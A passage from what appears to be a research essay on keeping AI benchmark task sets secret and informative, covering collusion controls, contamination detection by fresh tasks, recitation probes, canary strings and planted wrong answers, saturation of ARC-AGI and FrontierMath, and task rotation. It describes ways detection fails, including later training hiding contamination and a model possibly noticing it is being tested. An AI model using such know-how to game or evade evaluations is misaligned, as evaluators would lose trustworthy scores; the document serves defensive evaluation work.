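Laboratories can also pass a test by sharing answers. ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for organisations that run proficiency tests, defines test items to include data sets as well as physical samples. ISO/IEC (2023) requires organisers to plan how to prevent collusion and falsified results, and what to do if they suspect either. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the final draft of the same standard, requires a policy that keeps participants from gaining an advantage through early disclosure of the expected values. It also requires organisers to tell laboratories to treat test samples like routine ones, unless the test requires otherwise.

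Nobody knows how common collusion is. *Collusion and Falsification in PT* (Whetton, 2023) quotes opinions ranging from "extremely rare occurrence" to concerns serious enough to change procedures. Some proficiency-test organisers make laboratories declare that they used their normal staff and methods, tested the samples as often as they would a patient's, and did not talk to other participants. Others shorten deadlines or ask for raw data.

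A cleverer measure is to send different samples to different laboratories. In one of Whetton's examples, three versions of a sample have different concentrations, and the correct results cluster around 0.51, 0.66 and 0.79. A laboratory that copies from a neighbour with another version gives an obviously wrong answer. The versions must differ enough that a copied result wouldn't count as correct.

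Giving AI evaluators different halves of the task set would work well. Suppose an organiser splits 120 tasks into two halves, and the reference model solves 40% of one and 60% of the other. An evaluator that copied the score for the wrong half would be 20 points off, about five times the standard error of a single run. The split also limits leaks, because each evaluator holds only 60 tasks. If some of them become public, the organiser has fewer evaluators to investigate.

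Copying is easier to detect in AI testing than in chemistry, provided the organiser collects the result for every task. Whetton describes a medical scheme with 601 laboratories, where many honest participants report identical numbers because the results are so coarse. By contrast, two independent runs of the inconsistent model from the first section would match on all 120 tasks about once in 20 billion attempts. (If the evaluators use settings that make the model's answers repeatable, a perfect match is no longer suspicious.)

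### Where the comparison with laboratories fails

Withholding the expected score is the easiest laboratory practice for AI evaluators to adopt. The organiser can publish a cryptographic commitment to the reference result, then reveal the result after every evaluator has submitted its scores. If the reference model is well known, evaluators may be able to guess its score roughly, so the organiser could also offer the model under a code name. Some evaluators would probably recognise it from its style, but they would still have to guess its score on these tasks.

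After the first check, the evaluators that failed need to know the expected score to find their faults. A second check is then informative only if it uses tasks or models whose expected scores they don't yet know.

Unannounced tests are harder to arrange. Urine samples look much alike, but an evaluator that has seen a task before can recognise its wording. The organiser therefore needs unfamiliar tasks, as well as a believable reason for sending them. Whetton considers blind testing impractical as a routine even for laboratories, and better suited to periodic checks. A large institute could instead follow Houston and have a separate team slip calibration tasks into its ordinary work.

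Laboratories also use up their samples, because a small tube allows only a few measurements, which leave little to practise on or give away. But an AI evaluator can run a task a thousand times, keep it after the round and send exact copies to the other participants. Each new participant adds to the risk of a leak, so organisers have to replace tasks between rounds more often than a laboratory's need for new samples would suggest.

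A task's reference result can go out of date if a provider changes the model behind an API, even though the task's text stays the same. ISO/IEC requires organisers to confirm the values of any samples they keep for another round. An organiser of AI calibration tasks should likewise rerun the reference model before reusing a task, unless the model runs from downloaded weights. Otherwise an evaluator's correct measurement could differ from the outdated reference, and the evaluator could introduce a fault while trying to fix one that doesn't exist.

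## How can one tell that a secret task set has been compromised?

A leaked task looks the same as a secret one, so an evaluator has to look for signs of a leak in the models it tests. A model may write something it could only have learned from the tasks, or it may score too high, which is the only sign of adaptive overfitting.

### Comparison with fresh tasks

The most direct check is to write new tasks of the same kind, run the model on the old set and the new one, and compute the score gap. This needs no help from the developer, and it can catch adaptive overfitting as well as leaks. Its weakness is chance. For two independent sets of $n$ tasks and a model that would solve a share $p$ of all such tasks, the standard error of the gap is

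$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 120 tasks in each set and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6.5 points. A gap has to exceed about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| True score gap | Chance of detecting it with 120 tasks in each set | Tasks needed in each set for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% | 1,570 |
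| 10 points | 34% | 390 |
| 13 points | 52% | 230 |
| 20 points | 87% | 100 |

A serious leak can stay below the threshold. If 30 of the 120 tasks leak and the next model solves all 30 instead of half of them, its score rises by 12.5 points, an increase the evaluator would miss about half the time.

Running each task ten times lowers the threshold only to between 10 and 11 points for the inconsistent model from the first section. Checking many models produces false alarms, about one for every 20 clean models at the usual 95% confidence level.

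The two sets also need the same setup, since *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts the testing program among the things that determine a score.

### A leak or harder tasks?

The new tasks may be harder than the old ones, as the new ImageNet photographs probably were. One can distinguish this from a leak by testing an older model whose training ended before anyone outside saw the secret tasks. That model can't have learned them, so any gap between its scores on the two sets must come from difficulty or chance.

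| Model (invented numbers) | Secret set | Fresh tasks | Score gap | Gap beyond the older model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, frozen before the first exposure | 50% | 40% | 10 points | |
| New model A | 72% | 61% | 11 points | 1 point |
| New model B | 72% | 47% | 25 points | 15 points |

Difficulty explains almost all of model A's gap, but model B loses 15 points more than the older model does. The comparison loses little precision because all the models are tested on the same tasks, so chance differences in which tasks were drawn partly cancel out. If model B and the older model get different results on 30% of the tasks in each set, the extra gap has a standard error of about 6.7 points, which puts model B's 15 points just beyond what chance would plausibly produce.

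Holders of a calibration set may already have a suitable older model in their reference model, if they keep its weights. A model behind an API is a worse choice because providers withdraw old models.

The method assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models about equally. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it wouldn't. A young pupil takes two mathematics exams, one covering every school year and the other covering the lower years and university. The pupil may get the same score on both, because everything above the lower years is too hard. Similarly, a weak old model can score the same on two task sets when a strong new model does not, and the evaluator would mistake the gap between the new model's scores for a leak. Withholding a random half of the tasks from the start avoids most of this problem.

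### A reconstructed twin for TruthfulQA

Public tests rarely had a locked half, so Haimes and colleagues tried to build one afterwards. They chose TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and wrote a twin for part of it without any help from language models. The twin had to pass four tests:

1. Three models whose training data predated TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets.
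2. A statistical comparison of the questions' meanings had to find no significant difference.
3. A language model trained to sort questions into the two sets had to do no better than guessing. It was right 53.7% of the time, which is within chance of 50%.
4. People had to be unable to pick the new question out of three. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%.

Haimes and colleagues then ran 20 newer models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions, and GPT-4's gap was 11.1 points.

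Passing the four tests makes the twin plausible, but it doesn't prove that the two sets are equally hard. One of the older models had scores on the two sets that differed by 3.3 points, with an uncertainty of 8 points, so the tests could have missed a real difference of several points. Close matching is also difficult. When Haimes and colleagues examined 50 questions from GSM1k, another group's imitation of GSM8K, a trained classifier could tell them from the originals slightly better than chance.

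### Leaks that help with other tasks too

Rewriting old tasks takes less work than writing new ones, but comparing scores on the originals and the rewrites can miss most of a leak's effect. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four small models on 100 GSM8K problems and kept another 100 as controls. Averaged over four training runs per model, the leak raised accuracy on the original wording by 25 points relative to the controls, and on unseen rewrites with the same numbers and answers by 19 points. An evaluator who compared originals with rewrites would therefore see a gap of only 6 points. For one model, the gap was negative because the rewrites gained more than the originals.

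The result was even clearer on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize. The leak added 49 points on the original questions and 51 on rewrites that kept the answer options. The models were small and the leak was concentrated, so the exact shares may not carry over to larger models. But the comparison with unleaked problems showed the whole gain, which is a good reason to pay for fresh tasks.

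A rewrite can also be harder than its original. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene write private control problems and rewrite those too. Because the controls are private, any gap between scores on their original and rewritten versions must come from the rewriting. This method makes false accusations rare but also makes leaks hard to find. Their rule would detect a ten-point advantage on GSM8K in only 5% of audits with 200 audited problems and 60 controls, and in 58% of audits with 800 problems and 200 controls.

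Sometimes a model does no better on compromised tasks than on fresh ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. The model's score on a related test hardly moved, but this is weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because the model was close to guessing on the related test. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and 9 on the unseen half, so a comparison with fresh tasks would have revealed about half of the gain.

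In the MuSR case, scores on the leaked tasks would still predict scores on fresh ones, so the set would meet the narrow condition for being informative. But its scores would overstate the broader skill that the evaluator cares about. The evaluator would need a different test of the same skill to detect this.

### Public and semi-private scores at ARC Prize

ARC Prize tracks the gap between models' scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models should overfit to those first. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private set is becoming more exposed or overfitted.

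The policy also gives the largest difference that ARC Prize accepts when it verifies an outside submission. The expected direction depends on the version:

| Version | Expected difference | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public score higher, because the public tasks are easier | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Scores nearly equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private score higher, because the public games are harder | 15 points |

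The warning about a narrowing gap makes most sense for ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private score is already expected to be higher than the public one, so a leak of semi-private games would widen the gap. A narrowing gap would more likely mean that developers had trained on the public games. ARC-AGI-2 has almost no gap to narrow, and a leak should push the semi-private score above the public one.

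The gap between public and semi-private scores can also narrow for harmless reasons. Very good models solve nearly everything in both sets. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so its score on the public tasks could be at most 1.5 points higher. Developers may also remove the public tasks from their training data, which lowers public scores without changing semi-private ones. A narrowing gap is therefore a reason to run fresh tasks, but by itself it is poor evidence of a leak.

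The accepted ranges would be poor at detecting leaks, and ARC Prize doesn't present them as leak detectors. Suppose that, without a leak, a model would score 70% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 62% on the semi-private ones. A leak could raise the semi-private score by 18 points, to 80%, and the two scores would still be within the accepted 10 points of each other. The 3-point range for ARC-AGI-2 would instead cause false alarms. With 120 tasks in each set, the inconsistent model's scores from the first section would differ by more than 3 points in nearly half of all single runs, even if the sets were perfectly matched, and ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average.

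*GIM* (2026), which describes a test whose tasks draw on several mental abilities at once, compared the scores of 47 model configurations on its public and private tasks. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.97, and no model looked unusually strong on the public tasks. This is good evidence that publication gave no single model a large advantage, but a leak that raised both scores equally would have produced the same result.

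### Getting a model to recite the tasks

A high score can have many causes, but a model that writes out a long, distinctive task that wasn't in its prompt has almost certainly seen it in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the November 2026 study that found HumanEval problems in Baidu's model, looked for such recitations from 20 public tests in four base models. Base models have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants.

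The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and removed the signals that normally end its output after the answer. They then searched the rest of the output for other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
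|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande figures are a false alarm because WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model shown one can write the other without having been exposed to it. Secret tasks written from a template could cause the same false alarm.

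The strict matching rule, which requires both the question and the reference code to match, can also miss a leak. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions, but its reference code can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, yet only 6.1% counted as leaked under this rule.

OpenAI questioned models more actively about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects, each with the fix that a human programmer wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how GPT-5 received the description, fix and tests for each problem and had 15 turns to get details out of another model. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model revealed, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash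 all reproduced some fixes or problem descriptions. Claude, for example, quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word.

The fixes had long been public in the projects' own code. The recitations therefore show that the models had seen some solutions, but not that anyone had trained on the benchmark. If a model recited the solution to a secret task written from scratch, public code could not explain it.

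Questioning a model about a secret task through an API can expose the task again. Evaluators can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own machines, or by using only public tasks as the solved examples.

They can also search transcripts they already have. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades agents with hidden tests, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used an automatic judge to search transcripts for rules that appear in those tests but not in the instructions. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated such rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. Asked to list its instructions for a music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model might guess one such rule from general knowledge, but it is unlikely to guess four exact ranges.

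### Why a failure to recite clears nothing

A model can learn from a task without being able to repeat it, and the Benchleaking study notes that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data were clean.

Later training can also hide the evidence. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on half the questions from six tests, with worked answers. It averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model given similar training without the test questions. They then gave both models a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. When the practice problems were clean, the contaminated model still scored higher, at 45.6% compared with 40.5%.

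Wang and colleagues also tried ten detection methods, most of which look for signs that a model is unusually confident about questions it has seen. Before the reinforcement learning, one of the best methods ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Afterwards the model was about equally confident about both kinds of question, and detection became harder. When Wang and colleagues trained finished reasoning models on test questions and worked answers, almost every method did about as well as guessing.

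Another method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their original order than in shuffled versions. If it does, the model has probably seen the file, and the method gives the exact probability of a false alarm. But the method misses questions that arrived one at a time, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, and evaluators usually send tasks to an API that way.

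A developer's assurance that it searched its training data for the secret tasks is also weak evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues applied standard filters to training texts that posed or solved the same problem as a test question in different words, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. And a developer that deleted the secret tasks as promised has no copy to compare with its training data.

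### Marker strings

An evaluator can make tasks easier to recognise after a leak by placing a *canary*, a long random string, in every file of the task set. Developers can then remove files containing the string from their training data, and evaluators can check whether a model can complete it. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal digits and the evaluator supplies half, the chance of guessing the rest is about one in 18 quintillion. OpenAI recommends password protection for published tests and strict filtering by canaries.

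A canary string can reveal a leak only if it is copied along with the task. A string kept only in the evaluator's file would never reach a provider's logs. Putting it in the prompt would solve that problem, but might let the model detect that it is being tested. Someone who copies out a task can also omit the string. Canaries are still easy to add, and using a different one for each contractor or provider could show where a leak began.

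### Planted tasks with wrong answers

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, mark a test set so that they can tell whether a model has trained on it. They add an unusual phrase, such as "Trust your intuition", to a group of questions and list the same randomly chosen answer for all of them, whether or not it is correct. A model that trains on the set learns to give that answer when the phrase appears. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the planted answer 9.2% of the time before training on the set and 97.5% afterwards.

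Because the planted answers are random, the evaluator can calculate how often a clean model would look guilty. For each phrase, the evaluator checks whether the model's most common answer matches the planted one. With $B$ phrases and $K$ possible answers, the chance that a clean model matches at least $\tau$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=\tau}^{B}\binom{B}{i}\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{B-i}$$

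With eight phrases and ten possible answers for each, a clean model matches at least four about once in 200 times, and at least seven less than once in a million. Cheng and colleagues trained five models on such a set, and all five matched at least seven.

This limits false accusations, but the evaluator may still miss some leaks. The method is also weaker on small sets. If a tenth of the tasks were planted, as in these experiments, a 120-task set would have only 12 tasks to carry all the phrases, and those 12 couldn't count towards the score.

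The main limitation of planting wrong answers in a secret set's answer key is that this can't reveal an ordinary leak through an API. The provider's logs don't contain the key, so a company that trained on them would have to get answers elsewhere, perhaps from its own models, and would never learn the planted ones. Planted answers can still reveal a stolen file or a funder's improper use of the answers.

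SWE-bench Verified contained accidental traps. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the flawed problems had tests that required details missing from the description. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized this from the software's release notes.

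Passing a flawed task is not always suspicious. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Models had reached 80.3% on the public part, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. But some of those tasks are broken because their tests are too lenient, and where a task leaves out a detail, a model may guess it from the surrounding code.

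An evaluator can detect a leak by planting a detail that a model is very unlikely to guess. For example, the grading program for a secret programming task could require a function with a long random name that appears nowhere else. A model that used that name would almost certainly have learned it from a leaked copy of the grading program.

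## How long have secret task sets stayed informative?

The best-known secret task sets stopped being informative without any proven leak. FrontierMath's hardest tier went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in 14 months, and the second version of ARC-AGI did the same in about 20 months. A broader study of 60 benchmarks found that private test sets fared no better than public ones, though very few of the 60 were private.

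### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation from the scores of the top five models on each benchmark. If $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best and SE the standard error of the difference between them, then

$$\text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

An index near 1 means the top five are practically tied, and one near 0 means they are clearly apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper calls high or very high saturation.

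That count depends heavily on how the paper calculates the standard error. Its formula uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. A test with 120 tasks counts as if it had 11. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth scores 84%, the index is a high 0.84, whereas the ordinary standard error would give a low 0.15. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same category.

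Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, since the same two scores on 10,000 tasks would give an index of 0.20. But larger tests also have a real advantage because they can separate models that are closer together.

Of the tests over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so the top models may have similarly low scores on some of the 29.

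### What four private tests can show

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks, only four of which were private. Saturation looked much the same in the private and public benchmarks, and the researchers advise against relying on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

The advice is sensible, but four tests are too few to show that privacy makes no difference. Suppose that none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy. With 29 saturated benchmarks among 60, a random choice of four would include none of them about once in 15 times, so even that result would have missed the usual 5% standard. (Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which is somewhat more sensitive than counting.)

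The index also doesn't show why models tie. Suppose the top five models all score 97% on both a public test and a private one, but they have memorised many of the public test's answers and can do the private test's tasks. Both tests are equally saturated, but only the private score predicts performance on new tasks. Secrecy can therefore keep scores valid without delaying saturation.

The study does support the view that evaluators shouldn't expect secrecy to prevent saturation. It cites ARC-AGI as a benchmark that stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but the best models now solve more than 90% of the hidden tasks in its first two versions.

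### FrontierMath Tier 4

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had solved the last problem no model had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. It had revised the tier since launch, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same problems.

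OpenAI's access to many of the problems can explain little of the final score. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a tier of fewer than 50 problems, so it failed only about one. It must therefore have solved nearly all of the 20 problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI, unless the revision removed many of them. Anthropic had not commissioned any of the problems, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hardest ones that summer.

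Models were also solving problems that had no answer key to leak. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Real ability is by far the best explanation for why Tier 4 stopped being informative.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI scores come from two kinds of test. ARC Prize tests commercial models on its semi-private tasks. In its contests, entrants submit programs that run without internet access, and the final ranking depends on the fully private tasks.

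The table combines ARC Prize's results page with several other sources. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) covers the early contests, and IntuitionLabs gives the first scores on ARC-AGI-2. The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), the September 2026 figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest figures from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Date | ARC-AGI-1 (from 2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (from March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (from March 2026) |
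|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 20% (contest) | | |
| 2024 | 53.5% (contest) | | |
| Early 2025 | | No system above 5% | |
| November 2025 | | 24% (contest) | |
| December 2025 | | 37.6%, or 54% with extra software that refines the answers | |
| March 2026 | | | Below 1% |
| June 2026 (release of Claude Fable 5) | 98.5% | 89.2% | |
| September 2026 | | | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter |
| November to December 2026 | | 93.8%, and 91.25% (contest) | 81.2% standard, 100% with adapter |

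The December 2026 contest result is the best evidence that leaks were not why ARC-AGI-2 stopped being informative. Yi-Chia Chen's winning program solved 91.25% of the private tasks, which ARC Prize doesn't send to commercial providers. Three other teams passed 85%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored only slightly higher on the semi-private tasks, at 93.8%, so its score can be explained without a leak.

Overfitting through scores is also an unlikely cause, although the contests gave entrants many chances to do it. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, or about ten each. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), each run covers all 240 hidden tasks. During the contest, entrants see their scores on the 120 semi-private tasks. The 120 private tasks decide the final ranking, so they act as fresh tasks.

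NVARC, the team that won in 2025, scored 24.03% on the private tasks. IntuitionLabs lists 27.64% for the same team, which is probably its semi-private score. If so, the two scores differ by 3.6 points, which could easily be chance with 120 tasks in each set. Random guessing almost never works when the answer is a whole grid, and that probably protected the set more than its size did.

How long a task set stays informative can depend heavily on the test setup, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's two settings, which did much the same, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July without further training. Part of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came from poor memory handling rather than an inability to solve the games.

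With the adapter, the hidden games no longer separate the best models well, since GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5%. The games still separate models in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, followed by Astra with 70.3% and Argon with 49.8%. An evaluator who used the games for calibration without recording the setup could mistake a gap of more than 30 points between setups for a difference between models.

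### Familiarity with a type of task

By late 2025, ARC Prize suspected that the first two versions of its benchmark were losing value because models had trained on so many puzzles of the same type that the hidden ones differed only in the details. This can happen even if no hidden puzzles leak and no scores are returned.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could bring this about, starting with only the public examples. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, and checks the solutions with a program. It then trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden task closely resembles one in the training data.

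ARC Prize cites the colour code in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, described earlier, as evidence that something like this happened. The code shows that the model knew ARC puzzles well, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

An outsider would find it very difficult to measure the effect of practice on ARC-like puzzles. The cleanest comparison would need a second Gemini, trained in the same way but without any of those puzzles, and only Google could build one. Fresh ARC tasks wouldn't reveal the effect, because practice helps with those too, so the gap between scores on old and fresh tasks would stay near zero. A new type of puzzle would remove the advantage, but it might also be harder.

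Very small models give a rough idea of what practice can achieve. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and no general training on text. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

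Practice doesn't account for all of that. CompressARC, an even smaller system, solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, even though it starts afresh on each puzzle and learns from nothing else. The small models' results also don't show how the best systems got from about 36% to over 90%. General ability, much denser practice or both could have made the difference.

The top contest entries don't settle this either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with an open-source language model. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another part of the system revised their answers. One version also used weights trained on recordings of earlier attempts. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component, so the score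 can't easily be divided between practice and ability.

For a while, skill on ARC-AGI-1 carried over poorly to ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared seven systems tested on both and found that their scores were 2.5 to 3 times lower on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also harder, taking people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. Most of the difference in scores has since disappeared, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

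*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests understanding more directly and gives reason for caution. It asked five models to use the rule behind each puzzle in five ways, such as writing it as a program, repairing a wrong example and working backwards from the output. The models passed all five parts for 21% to 58% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but for only 1% to 8% of 50 new handmade puzzles.

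Beger and colleagues judge the new puzzles harder than ARC-AGI-1, so unfamiliarity explains only part of that drop. They also mostly used low reasoning settings, and newer models would probably do better. Still, a model's score on a familiar type of puzzle may overstate how well it understands the rule.

As in the MuSR experiment, familiarity leaves the set informative in the narrow sense. But ARC-AGI was meant to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. A developer can make it much less useful for that purpose by training on similar tasks, even if none of the secret tasks leak.

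### Lifetimes in months and in uses

ARC-AGI-1 stayed informative for about five years, until reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made rapid progress on it. Later sets stayed informative for much less time. Scores reached the ceiling in 14 months on FrontierMath Tier 4, in 15 to 20 months on ARC-AGI-2 (depending on whether 89% counts as the ceiling), and in less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. Starting with very hard tasks did little to delay this, since ARC-AGI-3 had the lowest scores at launch and the fastest rise.

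The number of times a task set has been used is a poor guide to how long it will stay informative. After 15,154 contest entries in 2025, the best program solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. The two 2026 contests drew another 98,208 entries, but that total includes entries for ARC-AGI-3. Contest entries also exposed the tasks far less than API tests do, because the programs ran offline and could not send the tasks anywhere.

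A calibration set can stay informative for longer than these figures suggest if its reference model never changes. But it may miss faults that affect only newer systems, such as the lost reasoning that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Four histories from two organisations are a very small sample, and probably not a typical one. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI are famous, so developers have more reason to work on them than on a government institute's unpublished tasks. The three short lifetimes are also not independent measurements of how long a secret set lasts. GPT-6 Astra brought FrontierMath Tier 4 and the adapter version of ARC-AGI-3 close to their ceilings in the same month, and ARC-AGI-2 reached its ceiling within the same half-year, so the three lifetimes are closer to a single observation of an unusually fast year.

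## How should tasks be rotated and retired?

Nobody can predict how long a secret set will stay informative, so an evaluator needs a rule for replacing tasks before anything goes wrong. *Rotation* means replacing tasks in use with unused ones, either on a schedule or after a set number of uses. Evaluators with a few hundred tasks should probably limit the number of uses and retire tasks immediately if they discover a leak. Rotation makes scores less precise because only part of the bank is in use at any time.

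### When to replace a task

| Trigger | What the evaluator needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Nothing more | Ignores how heavily the set has been used |
| A number of uses | Who has received the tasks, and how often | Some uses reveal far more than others |
| A spent feedback budget | How much each released score reveals | Small sets have no formal budget to spend |
| A detected leak | Scores on fresh tasks, or a model that recites a task | Usually comes late |

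Runs on the evaluator's own machines expose nothing to outsiders, so they shouldn't count as uses of a task. The evaluator should count how many outside companies have received the task and how many scores each has got back.

Waiting to detect a leak before rotating tasks is risky, because a comparison with 120 fresh tasks detects a 10-point score gap only about a third of the time. When the evaluator finds a leak, every score since the last clean check is in doubt, and regular rotation keeps the number of those scores small.

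Saturation is also a reason to retire a set, and Akhtar and colleagues offer their index partly to inform that decision. But rotating in unused tasks of the same difficulty won't fix saturation, because those tasks are just as easy for the models.

### A schedule for 600 tasks

Suppose an institute has a bank of 600 secret tasks and tests one model a month. It splits the bank at random into five lots of 120 and retires each lot after six tests. Each lot then lasts six months, and the whole bank lasts 30 tests, or two and a half years.

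The table compares this schedule with two simpler ways of using the same bank.

| Use of the 600 tasks | Standard error of a score near 50% | Tasks exposed after 1 test | Tasks exposed after 12 tests | Average uses per task after 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 every time | 2.0 points | 600 | 600 | 30 |
| A new random 120 every time | 4.6 points | 120 | About 559 | 6 |
| Five lots, one after another | 4.6 points | 120 | 240 | 6 |

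Random draws and fixed lots use each task equally often in the end, but random draws use up the unseen tasks faster. After a year, only about 41 tasks have never been sent out under random draws, compared with 360 under fixed lots. If a leak then ruins every task that a provider has received, an institute using fixed lots can continue for another year and a half.

Using one lot instead of all 600 tasks makes scores much less precise. A score of 50% is compatible with a true value between 46% and 54% when all 600 tasks are used, but between 41% and 59% when only one lot is used.

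The institute can also check for leaks when it changes lots. Because it split the bank at random, the second lot's tasks can serve as fresh tasks for checking the first. The check takes up one of the second lot's six uses and requires no extra tasks.

A more serious problem is that the tasks may become too easy before the institute has used them all. FrontierMath's hardest tier stayed hard enough for only 14 months. If the 600 tasks became too easy for the best models after the same time, the institute would be using the third lot, and it would learn nothing about those models from the last two. It could write later lots nearer the time and make them harder, but then a difference in scores between two lots might only reflect their difficulty. A reasonable compromise is to write 240 tasks a year and split each year's batch at random into two lots, so that each lot can be compared with another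 of equal difficulty.

### What a coaching firm did to the GRE

Exams for people ran into the same problem when they moved to computers. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require. ETS gave the paper version four times a year, with different questions each time. The computer version, introduced in November 1993, ran almost every day and reused the same pool of questions. It was *adaptive*, meaning that a program chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers.

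In 1994 the coaching firm Kaplan sent employees to each take the computer version of the GRE once and remember as many questions as they could. Twenty of them collected 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Later reports, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, give 22 test takers in nine cities. Kaplan showed its results to ETS, which suspended computer testing for the last week of December.

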